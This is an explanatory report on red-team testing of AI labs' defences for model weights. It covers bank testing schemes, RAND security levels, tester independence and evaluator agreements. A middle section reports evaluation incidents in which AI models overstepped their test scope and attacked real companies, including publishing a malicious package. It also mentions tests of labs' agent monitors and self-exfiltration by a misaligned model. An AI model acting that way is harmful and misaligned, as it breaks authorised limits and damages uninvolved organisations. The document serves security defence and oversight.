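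A live test can find weaknesses that nobody planned, such as an old backup, a former contractor's account that still works, or an alert that an analyst ignores because a hundred others arrived that morning. A replica built from the official plans will probably have none of these, and its defenders may know that anything happening on it is a test. The replica also becomes less accurate as the company changes its real systems, unless someone updates it.

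Live tests are also less realistic because the testers have to avoid causing damage. The ECB warns that they could crash a system, interrupt a service, or lose, change or disclose data. At a lab, they could ruin part of an expensive training run. Few companies would let them install altered firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) on a working cluster of AI chips, although a real intruder might try it. For destructive attacks, the Bank of England lets testers get into a position to do the damage but go no further, though it concedes that this has less impact than a full test.

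A lab can have the team attack live systems until it controls a machine that runs the model, then try the riskier hardware attacks on a spare machine with the same chips and settings. If both stages succeed, together they show a plausible path to the weights, provided the team starts the second stage with only the access it gained in the first. The control team should record every difference between the spare and the real machine, since any of them could explain the result.

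### What an AI developer would have to change

With few changes, an AI developer could adopt most of the bank procedure, including the small control team, the secret start, the flags, the long attack and the clean-up. The ECB designed TIBER-EU mainly for finance but notes that other sectors, such as telecommunications and utilities, can use it.

The method for choosing systems would need more work. Banks start with the functions whose failure would most harm their business or the financial system. A research cluster could be offline for a week without much harm to a lab's customers, so a lab using the banks' method might leave it out even though it holds a complete copy of the strongest model. A lab has to choose systems based on where its weights are and who can reach them.

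A lab would also have to replace the public authority, which under European rules can reject a scope or an unqualified tester and refuse the final attestation. Under CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme, testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of manipulating the exercise. The Bank's examples of manipulation are excluding vulnerable systems from the scope, warning the defenders, altering the final report and pressing the testers for a favourable result. In a private exercise, the company usually writes the scope, pays the testers and receives the report. Outsiders may not learn what the company excluded unless one of them reviews the scope or the contract lets the testers disclose it.

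The three-year interval doesn't transfer well to AI labs either. The ECB chose it because the tests take a lot of money and effort, as they would at a lab. But a frontier developer may train several generations of models in three years and move them to new data centres. The lab would probably need smaller tests in between, at least after major changes to how it stores or runs its weights.

### A worked example

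Suppose Marrowby AI, an invented company, claims to protect its strongest model at SL3 and hires an outside team to test that claim. The scope of the test could fit on one page.

| Item | What Marrowby and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | Marrowby protects the weights of its strongest model at SL3 |
| Attackers | (1) A crime group with up to ten professionals and no access; (2) a researcher with an ordinary account and badge; (3) the crime group again, starting from a maintenance contractor's account |
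| Goals | Read the whole dummy model, obtain its decryption key, and copy the model to an outside server that the control team owns. Finding any readable copy of real weights also counts |
| Systems and buildings | Office network, research and training clusters, model servers, backups, code-approval system and staff laptops; two offices; Marrowby's locked area in a rented data centre |
| People | All staff and on-site contractors, whom testers may deceive by email, by phone or in person |
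| Setting | Live systems, except that attacks on chips and firmware use a spare rack with the same settings |
| Time | 16 weeks, with the scenarios running side by side. The control team logs any help it gives |
| Who knows | Six people: the chief executive, the head of security, the chief lawyer, one storage engineer, one board member and a contact at the data centre |
| Permission | The chief executive signs for Marrowby. The cloud provider and the data-centre operator agree in writing to a list of tests |
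| Forbidden | Bribes, threats and blackmail; employees' homes and personal devices; customers' data; damage to equipment; opening, changing or moving real weights |
| Stop if | The team can read real weights, finds signs of a real intruder, endangers a person or disrupts a training run. Any member of the control team can call a halt at any hour |
| Captured data | Testers keep it encrypted on Marrowby's machines and delete it after reviewing the attack with the defenders. Marrowby changes every exposed password and key |

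This scope has gaps. Intruders got into LastPass through an employee's home computer, but Marrowby has put home computers off limits because it has no right to authorize attacks on them. It can cover part of that route by giving the testers a work laptop and treating it as already compromised. The final report should say that the testers started with that laptop and didn't attempt the break-in at home.

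Other exclusions would do much more harm. Suppose Marrowby excludes the research cluster because its researchers have a deadline. That would put many of the likeliest stray copies of the model and the most permissive tools off limits. The testers would have to attack the better-guarded production servers, while a real thief could take the same model from the research cluster. If the testers failed, Marrowby would have evidence only about a route that a thief would have little reason to use.

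Or suppose Marrowby, perhaps out of consideration for its staff, forbids the testers to use any employee's account, whether they obtain it by deception or receive it from the control team. This rule removes the insider scenario, which a test of an SL3 claim has to include. It also prevents the simulated crime group from logging in with a stolen password, which is how an intruder got into Uber. Marrowby could stop every attack the rules allowed and still lose its weights to a researcher who decided to sell them.

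## Access, money and skill at each security level

A test's scope sets out where testers may go, but how far they get also depends on their starting access, time, money and skill. In its benchmarks, RAND asks for more of all four as the security level rises.

### Testing requirements from SL1 to SL5

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Testing that RAND adds | Who does it |
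|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A search for flaws at least once a year | The company's own security team |
| SL2 | A review and penetration test before the company considers the system secure | An accredited outside organisation |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, and tests of physical access | The security team does the continuous testing |
| SL3 | A red-team exercise with substantial funding, designs and code, employee credentials, and further access on request | An elite outside team |
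| SL4 | Red-teaming of the physical defences around the weights, and continuing research into attacks on the software that gives access to them | The outside team also needs a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | A constant search for unknown flaws | A dedicated team of top specialists |

At SL2, RAND asks only that outside testers be accredited. At SL3, it looks for a record of finding and exploiting flaws, and for knowledge of operating system internals and of how the most persistent hacking groups operate. People with these skills often come from teams like Google's Project Zero, which hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software.

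The SL3 team should pay special attention to the weight interface, the software through which authorised people use the weights, and to the authentication system that checks who those people are. Testing the interface takes some knowledge of machine learning, and a tester who specialises in office networks might miss a flaw in it. For example, RAND warns that engineers could easily extract the weights through an interface that lets them run the model with any loss function (a formula that scores how far an output is from the desired one) and returns the score.

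Banerjee and Aarne observe that conventional red teams typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of state hackers. They would give the two groups separate exercises, but both groups would need to examine the interface in a test of weight theft.

The physical exercise at SL4 focuses on the isolated machine, room or data centre that holds the weights, which RAND calls the protected setup. At SL5 the dedicated team looks for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to both the software's maker and the wider security community. RAND does not say that this team must come from outside the lab.

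RAND does not give a figure for the "substantial funding" in an SL3 exercise or set a minimum length for the exercise, so two companies could both follow the benchmark and buy very different amounts of testing.

### Why testers get a head start

In a white-box test, the company gives the testers its designs and code. In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain, such as an employee's account. The SL3 exercise combines the two. Both methods save time, which matters because testers have far less of it than a state does.

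Suppose an attacker would need 20 weeks to gain access to an employee's account at a lab and another eight weeks to reach the weights. A 12-week test that started without any access would end before the testers had an account, and the lab might conclude that its weights were safe. Testers who received an account on the first day would reach the weights with four weeks to spare.

A lab with good outer defences still has to plan for their failure, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed. RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, perhaps because they are insiders or have "spent more time researching the system than its developers". Giving testers an employee's account puts them in roughly the position of an insider,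 and giving them the system's designs and code brings them closer to that of an attacker who has studied it at length.

Access can also stand in for methods that testers can't use, such as training an agent and getting that person hired. RAND estimated that a single OC5 operation has a better than 80% chance of doing this at an average technology company, compared with at most 20% for an OC3 operation. No testing firm will spend years preparing an agent, but the lab can give a tester the account and badge that such an agent would have. Similarly, it can imitate a zero-day by giving testers control of the machine that the flaw would have exposed.

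A security test that tries only remote attacks can give a good result to a system that insiders could break into. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's cybersecurity tests of weapons under development. One system kept out remote users but not insiders, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications.

Advance information makes up for only some of the time that testers lack. The weapon testers had classified specifications, but according to Lawfare's *Summary* of the GAO report, their time and resources were so limited that they were unlikely to have found every vulnerability. KETR, a public radio station, reported that they also faced limits on attacking contractors' systems.

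### What a head start leaves untested

If testers are given an account at the start, the exercise does not show whether an attacker could steal one or whether the lab would notice the theft. The lab could object that its staff would have caught a real attacker weeks earlier, and the results would neither support nor refute that claim.

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes honeypots, and SL4 adds monitoring systems that most employees can't see. Testers given the lab's complete security plan would know which files to avoid and what sets off an alarm, so their success in staying hidden would be poor evidence that an intruder without the plan could do the same.

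Detection needs its own test because defenders can ignore a working alarm. In one weapon test, Lawfare recounts, administrators ignored intrusion warnings because the warnings were always red. In another, testers deliberately crashed a system, and its users suspected nothing because it crashed so often. Bank exercises let defenders react naturally for this reason, according to *Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, an account of such tests by the consultancy PwC Luxembourg.

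A lab can get both kinds of evidence by running the exercise in stages. For example, it could divide 16 weeks as follows:

- In weeks 1 to 6, the testers have no inside information or access, and the defenders don't know about the exercise.
- In weeks 7 to 11, they have an ordinary researcher's account and laptop, even if they failed to steal one.
- In weeks 12 to 16, they also have the designs, the code and an account that can use the weight interface.

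The final report should give a separate result for each stage. If the testers fail in the first and succeed in the second, the lab learns that its outer defences held for six weeks but that a dishonest researcher could take the model.

In European bank tests, the control team can give testers a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them continue when they are stuck and short of time. This is more flexible than a fixed timetable, and testers get help only if they need it. But a company that wanted a flattering result could delay the help until little time remained, which fixed dates for each stage would prevent.

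For attacks on the training process, Banerjee and Aarne propose the opposite order. Testers would begin with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then lose some of these advantages in each round. This would expose the worst internal weaknesses early and show how strong the defences must be to stop attackers with a given set of advantages. But testers can't forget designs they have read, so the later rounds would need a new team to show what an uninformed attacker could do. A lab that can afford only one team would do better to start that team without inside access or knowledge.

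### Testers and the ban on outside access

RAND's benchmarks for third-party access are hard to reconcile. At SL3, testers should get any access they request if it lets them test another part of the system, yet no third-party service may have access to the weights. RAND may have meant that rule for hosting companies and software vendors rather than testers. But at SL4, RAND explicitly says third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected setup, and it also wants a red team to test the physical security of that setup. It does not explain how a company should do both.

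The ban makes sense in itself because every tester with access to the weights is another person whom a foreign state could bribe, threaten or hack. One way to reconcile it with red-teaming is to interpret it as banning only access that the lab grants. Testers could then attack the boundary and stop once they had shown they could cross it, but everything beyond the boundary would remain untested.

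The SL4 benchmark includes attempts to copy data out from the server that stores the weights. RAND doesn't say that outsiders have to make these attempts, so an outside team could design the attack and have a vetted employee carry it out. However, the employee may be worse at improvising when something unexpected happens, and the testers would have to trust the employee's account of what happened.

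Another solution is to test equipment before any weights are on it. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for companies to assess a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for instance by confirming that the host computer can't read a chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. An outside team could do this without access to a model. It could also attack a complete data centre before the lab moves its weights in. According to a researcher's profile on the website of MATS, an AI research training programme, the group behind the SL5 Standard is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, and these might serve as targets. However, a mock or empty data centre would not contain the mistakes that people make in daily use.

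The SL5 Standard also shows how a lab might let outsiders in. Its network design confines the weights to small enclaves, so testers could have accounts, code and wide access in the outer network without being able to read the weights. For physical access, Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five sensitivity levels with progressively deeper vetting. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas unescorted. Anyone else, including a vendor, needs a continuous escort from someone at that level, and the company logs everything the visitor does. An escorted tester could inspect doors, cables and racks and look for places to attach a device, but could not test whether guards would notice a lone intruder.

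Designs and code need protection too. Under the SL4 benchmark, a company treats important details of its weight security as sensitive and doesn't discuss them outside secure locations. At SL3, any supplier that could reach sensitive material needs security comparable to the company's own. Taken literally, this means a firm testing an SL3 lab needs roughly SL3 security itself, including a security team of at least two dozen people, which may be more than a specialist testing firm employs in total. The lab can largely avoid this problem if the testers read and store everything on the lab's machines and take nothing away.

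Even if a lab combined all these arrangements, no outsider would test how people handle the real weights inside the protected setup on a normal working day.

### What a private team can imitate

Prices for red-team exercises are hard to find, which makes it difficult for a company to imitate an attacker by matching the attacker's budget. DORA TLPT, an unsigned online guide to the EU's tests of banks, says there is no published price list and advises banks to budget for a multiple of the cost of a standard penetration test. Labour is easier to compare. One vendor in Guenther's 2020 interviews quoted for a red-team exercise with two testers over three weeks, or six person-weeks. The table compares this with RAND's attacker classes, counting "several weeks" as four weeks, "several months" as 17 weeks and "years" as two years. It also includes a hypothetical 16-week exercise with ten testers,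 at an assumed $10,000 per tester per week.

| Attacker or exercise | People and time | Person-weeks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 attacker | 1 person, 4 weeks | 4 | Up to $10,000 |
| Exercise quoted in 2020 | 2 people, 3 weeks | 6 | – |
| Invented large exercise | 10 people, 16 weeks | 160 | $1.6 million |
| OC3 crime group | 10 people, 17 weeks | 170 | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 attacker | 100 people, 1 year | 5,200 | Up to $10 million |
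| OC5 attacker | 1,000 people, 2 years | 104,000 | Up to $1 billion |

The exercise quoted in 2020 involves slightly more work than an OC2 attack but only about a twenty-eighth as much as an OC3 attack. Withstanding it would only weakly support a lab's claim to SL3, unless the testers had a large head start. The invented exercise involves close to the same amount of labour as an OC3 attack but costs more than the attackers would spend. This may be because testers are paid whether or not they get in, while criminals may work for a share of the proceeds.

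At OC4, it no longer makes sense for a red team to copy the attacker's budget. The attacker has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each with nothing left for equipment, which is realistic only for a state that already has its tools. RAND gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, which might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop. A testing firm that bought it for one exercise would spend half of an OC3 attacker's $1 million budget. For comparison with the OC5 budget, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to all its cyber operations in 2020.

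A strong private team can imitate attackers up to OC3 fairly well. It can imitate a crime group if it has several months, and an insider if the lab provides an account and a badge. It can also imitate parts of an OC4 operation, because former intelligence officers know many of the methods and the lab can supply a password or an infected laptop that a state would obtain itself. But it can't legally tap a telephone network, and no government will shield the team's staff from prosecution. Against OC5, it can test whether a particular defence stops a technique it knows about, but not whether the defence stops a technique years ahead of public knowledge.

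In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that commercial penetration testing cannot replicate advanced state techniques. The essay proposes quarterly exercises, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA, that would use zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials.

Testers don't always need a state's best tools to find serious weaknesses. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA red team attacked US military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and found the defences inadequate. In one of the weapon tests the GAO reviewed, two people gained initial access in an hour and full control within a day, according to AFCEA. A private team could find weaknesses this basic, so a lab should probably use one before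 asking an intelligence agency for help.

RAND drew up its attacker classes in 2024, and AI has since made some of the skills they describe much easier to acquire. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts among the reasons cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading AI model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Both testers and criminals can use such models to do more in 16 weeks than a team of ten could in 2024, so a red team that worked without AI agents would now underestimate what even a small gang could do. AI does not give a private team a state's legal cover or its long-established access to other organisations, and a lab can only give testers access to systems it controls.

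## Who does the testing, and how far they are independent

A team that tries to steal a lab's weights may have to break into networks, deceive staff, enter buildings and find flaws in the software that runs large models. Few organisations can do all of this. The organisations that offer to test AI companies differ in how much they depend on those companies' money and goodwill.

### Four kinds of tester

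Commercial red-team firms have the most practice at attacking organisations. Banks hire them for threat-led tests, so they know how to run a long, secret attack on live systems and how to get permission for it. They also have plenty of clients outside AI, so they can risk displeasing a lab. They are usually weak in machine learning, as Banerjee and Aarne noted.

AI-security specialists understand models better, but there is less public evidence of their skill at breaking into companies. Irregular, for example, builds simulated networks and measures how well new models can attack them. That work takes security knowledge but differs from getting into a guarded data centre. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), the firm raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include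 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist that loses one as a client loses a large part of its market.

Nonprofit evaluators mostly study how models behave. METR, one of the best known, announced in August 2026 that it had raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably turn down work more easily than a firm that depends on fees. It has also done some red-teaming inside labs. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and keep them secure. Later, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but they were small, taking about three and six person-weeks, compared with roughly 170 for RAND's OC3 crime group.

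Government teams don't depend on labs for business. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*), and its US counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Both institutes are mainly known for testing models rather than labs' security. Intelligence agencies have attack skills that no private firm can match, but a lab may hesitate to show any government, especially a foreign one, how to get into its systems.

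A lab that wants to test an SL3 claim would therefore probably need both a red-team firm and people who know how the lab's models run. But whether outsiders should trust the result depends on the terms under which the team works.

### Five powers over a test

"Third party" means only that the testers come from outside the lab. How independent they are depends on who chooses them, who pays them, who sets the scope of the test, and who may publish or redact the results.

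A company that chooses its own testers can pick a team known for mild reports, and if it also pays them, they have a reason to go easy on it to win the next contract. The company's control of the scope may matter even more in a security test, because excluding one research cluster can turn a likely fail into a pass. If the testers have no right to publish, the company can announce only the good results.

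Redaction is harder to judge because a security report needs some of it. The public doesn't benefit from publishing a route to the weights that still works. But a company that can redact the report could also remove the evidence readers need to check its conclusion.

One organisation doesn't have to hold all five powers. European banks share them with a public authority. No such authority oversees AI companies, so they have had to negotiate terms with each evaluator.

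### The embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Anthropic started with METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

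OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Power | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
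| Choosing the team | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each embedded employee |
| Paying | Anthropic's stated principle is that evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Setting scope and access | Employee-like access for risk assessments | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
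| Publishing | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redacting | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |

The lack of a veto in the Anthropic deal is a real concession, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) treats it as the main news. Transluce's terms with OpenAI are more restrictive, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It did obtain two useful protections: it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

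Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is writing mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

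Mowshowitz welcomed the assessors as credible but concluded that OpenAI's programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Some METR employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

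Gyges learned of those ties from METR's own disclosure, which counts in METR's favour. METR has also published unwelcome findings about both companies' monitoring. It may never have wanted the job that Gyges says it can't do. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. None of this answers the point about revocable access. Until a law or a contract prevents a lab from ending an evaluator's access, the evaluator has to consider that it might lose that access if it writes a harsh report.

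### Whether the agreements cover theft of weights

The companies have described work on models and their safeguards, but no attempt to find out whether an outsider or an employee could take the weights. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that its initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo is looking for models that subvert their safeguards, and Goodfire is analysing models' internals. METR is examining a large training run and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors again. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

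METR's role at Anthropic could be broader. Amodei described embedded evaluators as people who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", and Anthropic's commitments include protecting its weights. METR might therefore ask for evidence that, for example, two people approve each access. Such an audit would not show whether an attacker could get around the rule. The reviews METR had published of Anthropic's risk reports by early November covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research.

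The monitoring tests are relevant to theft by a misaligned model that copies itself out of the lab, because a monitor that misses an agent's other misbehaviour could miss that too. But a criminal with a stolen password might never encounter those monitors. A lab's use of outside evaluators is therefore not evidence that its weights are safe from human thieves, unless the evaluators' published scope includes a test of such theft.

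### Testers as a way in

A red team holds a lab's logins, designs and lists of unrepaired flaws, which can make the team a target. If Marrowby AI, the invented company from the earlier example, takes three months to fix the flaws found in its exercise, the testers' report describes a usable route to its weights throughout. An attacker who can't get into Marrowby might find the testing firm easier to break into.

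Attackers have already targeted METR. In August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In the first, attackers stole an API key for public models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of giving evaluators access to models, including theft of the model. Two others apply directly to security testers: someone may steal an evaluator's credentials, or an evaluator's access may continue after the work has ended. A firm that tests several labs poses a further risk, because a single break-in at its offices could expose weaknesses at all of them.

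Some of the precautions reduce the testers' independence. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. This is sensible when a foreign state might try to place an agent on the team, but it could also let OpenAI keep out a tester it finds awkward. Company-owned laptops keep sensitive files inside the building, but they also let the company watch what the testers are doing. A lab that wants a fair test of its monitoring would have to keep its defenders from seeing records of the testers' activity.

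### When AI systems left their test environments

In the summer of 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI models had left hacking tests and attacked real systems. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment run by OpenAI rather than an outside testing firm. The models had no direct internet access there, but they found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach a machine that did, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*.

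After that disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three more incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments from Irregular. The models were told to break into fictional targets and retrieve hidden information. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

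In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing.

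OpenAI (2026) also reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, again because of a coincidence of names. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident of its own, which its first search had missed. It happened in January, also in a test that Irregular had built.

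Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was open by mistake and attributes the choice of name to human oversight. Irregular maintained that the customers' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario. That seems inconsistent with Anthropic's July account, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the incident involving the shared name, which its post mainly discusses. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", and he complained that outsiders could not check anything in the post.

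In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that its models had also acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

The failure is worrying for anyone choosing a security tester because it was basic and went undetected for months. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that cutting off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Irregular pointed out in its defence that such events occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps,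 in logs that were full of attacks anyway. That is a fair account of the difficulty, but any firm whose business is running hacking tests has to solve it.

AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem. It had given models internet access to make its test more realistic, and it identified 19 incidents in which they exceeded their permissions. Two involved an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. In its public report, AISI gave the number of incidents, named the models and promised an independent review. Irregular did none of these in its post.

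The incidents do not show that a tester leaked a lab's weights or secrets. Anthropic's tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer. The incidents are also weak evidence about how well Irregular or any other firm would red-team a lab's network, because Irregular was testing models' hacking ability at the time.

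Limits on what testers may target matter more when a red team uses AI agents. An agent told to reach a lab's weights could enter a supplier's network or an unrelated website if that looked like a route to them. The testers would need technical limits on where the agent can connect, and someone watching it who can stop it, because a written list of forbidden targets would not be enough.

### Making outside access safer

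In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) wrote that evaluators who need deep access to a model would ideally work on the developer's premises, but they thought this unfeasible at the time. They focused instead on protecting remote work through secure hardware, confidentiality agreements and limits on what leaves the system. A year and a half later, Anthropic and OpenAI had both brought evaluators into their offices.

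Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, set out a fuller scheme with support from Google. The scheme matches each type of access to the risks it creates, then assigns safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. Evaluators would get only the access they need, for a limited time, and everyone would plan for the possibility that an intruder is already inside.

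The scheme is for people who evaluate models, and a security red team would have to adapt it. Its highest level of access gives an evaluator both the weights and documents about the security architecture. A red team needs the documents but should not receive the weights, since the exercise tests whether it can get them.

Developers have also begun to set terms for outside testing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. In a security test, that time protects everyone while a flaw remains unfixed. Without a deadline, though, a company could delay an embarrassing report by delaying the repair.

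### Who writes the standards

The same few organisations often test the labs and help decide what good testing is. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report that defined the security levels. After the summer's incidents, Irregular said it would write a paper on best practice for hacking tests, and OpenAI, one of its clients, plans to take part. Apollo published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) less than seven weeks before it announced its own pilot at OpenAI. The labs being tested also help set standards. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for assessments.

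A vendor that writes a standard might build it around the services it sells, leave out requirements that its clients would fail, or overlook its own weaknesses. Before 2026, evaluators writing a standard could easily have covered model testing in detail and included very little about checking whether the test machines had an internet connection.

The main argument for letting testing firms help write standards is that hardly anyone else has the knowledge. Irregular now knows in detail how a realistic test can go wrong, and a standards committee without such people would probably write rules that don't work. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another firm that tests models for leading labs, told Semafor that following every existing best practice might not be enough and that the field probably needs new ones. A vendor also doesn't always benefit from lenient standards, since stricter ones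 create more work for testers. Irregular's chief executive was only one of the RAND report's six authors.

These replies justify letting vendors advise, but not giving them the final say. Tlaie and Farrell propose that established standards bodies write the technical rules and that national authorities accredit the evaluators. Such an authority could also vet individual testers, so that a lab would no longer need a veto over who tests it. Until one exists, a lab could at least avoid hiring a firm to certify it against a standard the firm helped write, or disclose that role when it publishes the result.

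## How an exercise runs from first entry to report

An exercise produces usable evidence only if the people running it keep good records, because it is hard to work out months later when an intruder got in or which alert somebody ignored. The ECB wants testers to log every action and brief the control team at least once a week. Its framework describes the stages of an attack but lets testers improvise when they meet an obstacle. The table adapts those stages to an attempt to steal a dummy weight file and adds a retest.

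| Stage | What happens | What to record | Defence measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The team studies staff, suppliers and systems that face the internet | What an outsider could learn, and from where | How much the company reveals |
| First entry | The team gets its first account, machine or open door | The time, the route and every failed attempt | Email filters, help-desk checks, software updates, locks |
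| Wider access | The team moves to other machines and accounts | Each account and machine, and how the team got it | Barriers between networks, limits on accounts |
| Approach to the target | The team finds the dummy file and tries to read it | Which controls stopped or delayed the team | Encryption, key management, approval rules |
| Attempted removal | The team tries to copy the dummy to an outside server | When copying started, how much left, which alerts went off | Limits on outgoing data, monitoring, speed of response |
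| Disclosure | The control team tells the defenders about the exercise | What the defenders already knew or suspected | Detection, without the benefit of hindsight |
| Joint replay | Both sides go through the attack step by step | Steps that appear in the logs but that nobody noticed | Logging and alert rules |
| Report | The testers explain what they found and why it was possible | Evidence for each finding | None directly |
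| Repair | The company fixes each flaw and its cause | Who is responsible, the deadline, any risk the company accepts | Management's willingness to act |
| Retest | The testers try the attack again | Whether it fails, and what stops it | The repair |

### How CISA got into one organisation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises for American organisations and has published detailed accounts of several. The organisations described here had large office networks but were not AI companies and had no model weights to defend, so the exercises are more informative about the early stages of an attack on a lab than about the last ones.

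CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A, 21 November 2024) is one of the most useful accounts of such an exercise. A critical infrastructure operator requested the exercise, which lasted about three months. The team started with no inside knowledge. In the first phase, it tried to get in, stay hidden and reach sensitive business systems that a few trusted people inside the organisation had chosen as targets. In the second phase, it took 13 deliberately conspicuous actions to provoke a response.

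The team first sent deceptive emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security product that the team didn't know about blocked both and raised an alert, which none of the defenders read. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing systems and found a web shell, a hidden page that lets someone run commands on a server remotely. The organisation thought an outsider had probably left it during earlier security testing. CISA considered the web shell serious enough to report immediately, then continued the exercise through it.

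Within a week the team had moved to several other servers. It found 61 private keys and a readable password on a badly configured shared drive, and two of the accounts it obtained had full control of hundreds of servers. About two weeks after entry, the team took over a domain controller, the machine that controls who can log in across a Windows network, and could then reach nearly every Windows machine. It got into several sensitive systems, including a dashboard for monitoring industrial equipment, but never found a path to the equipment.

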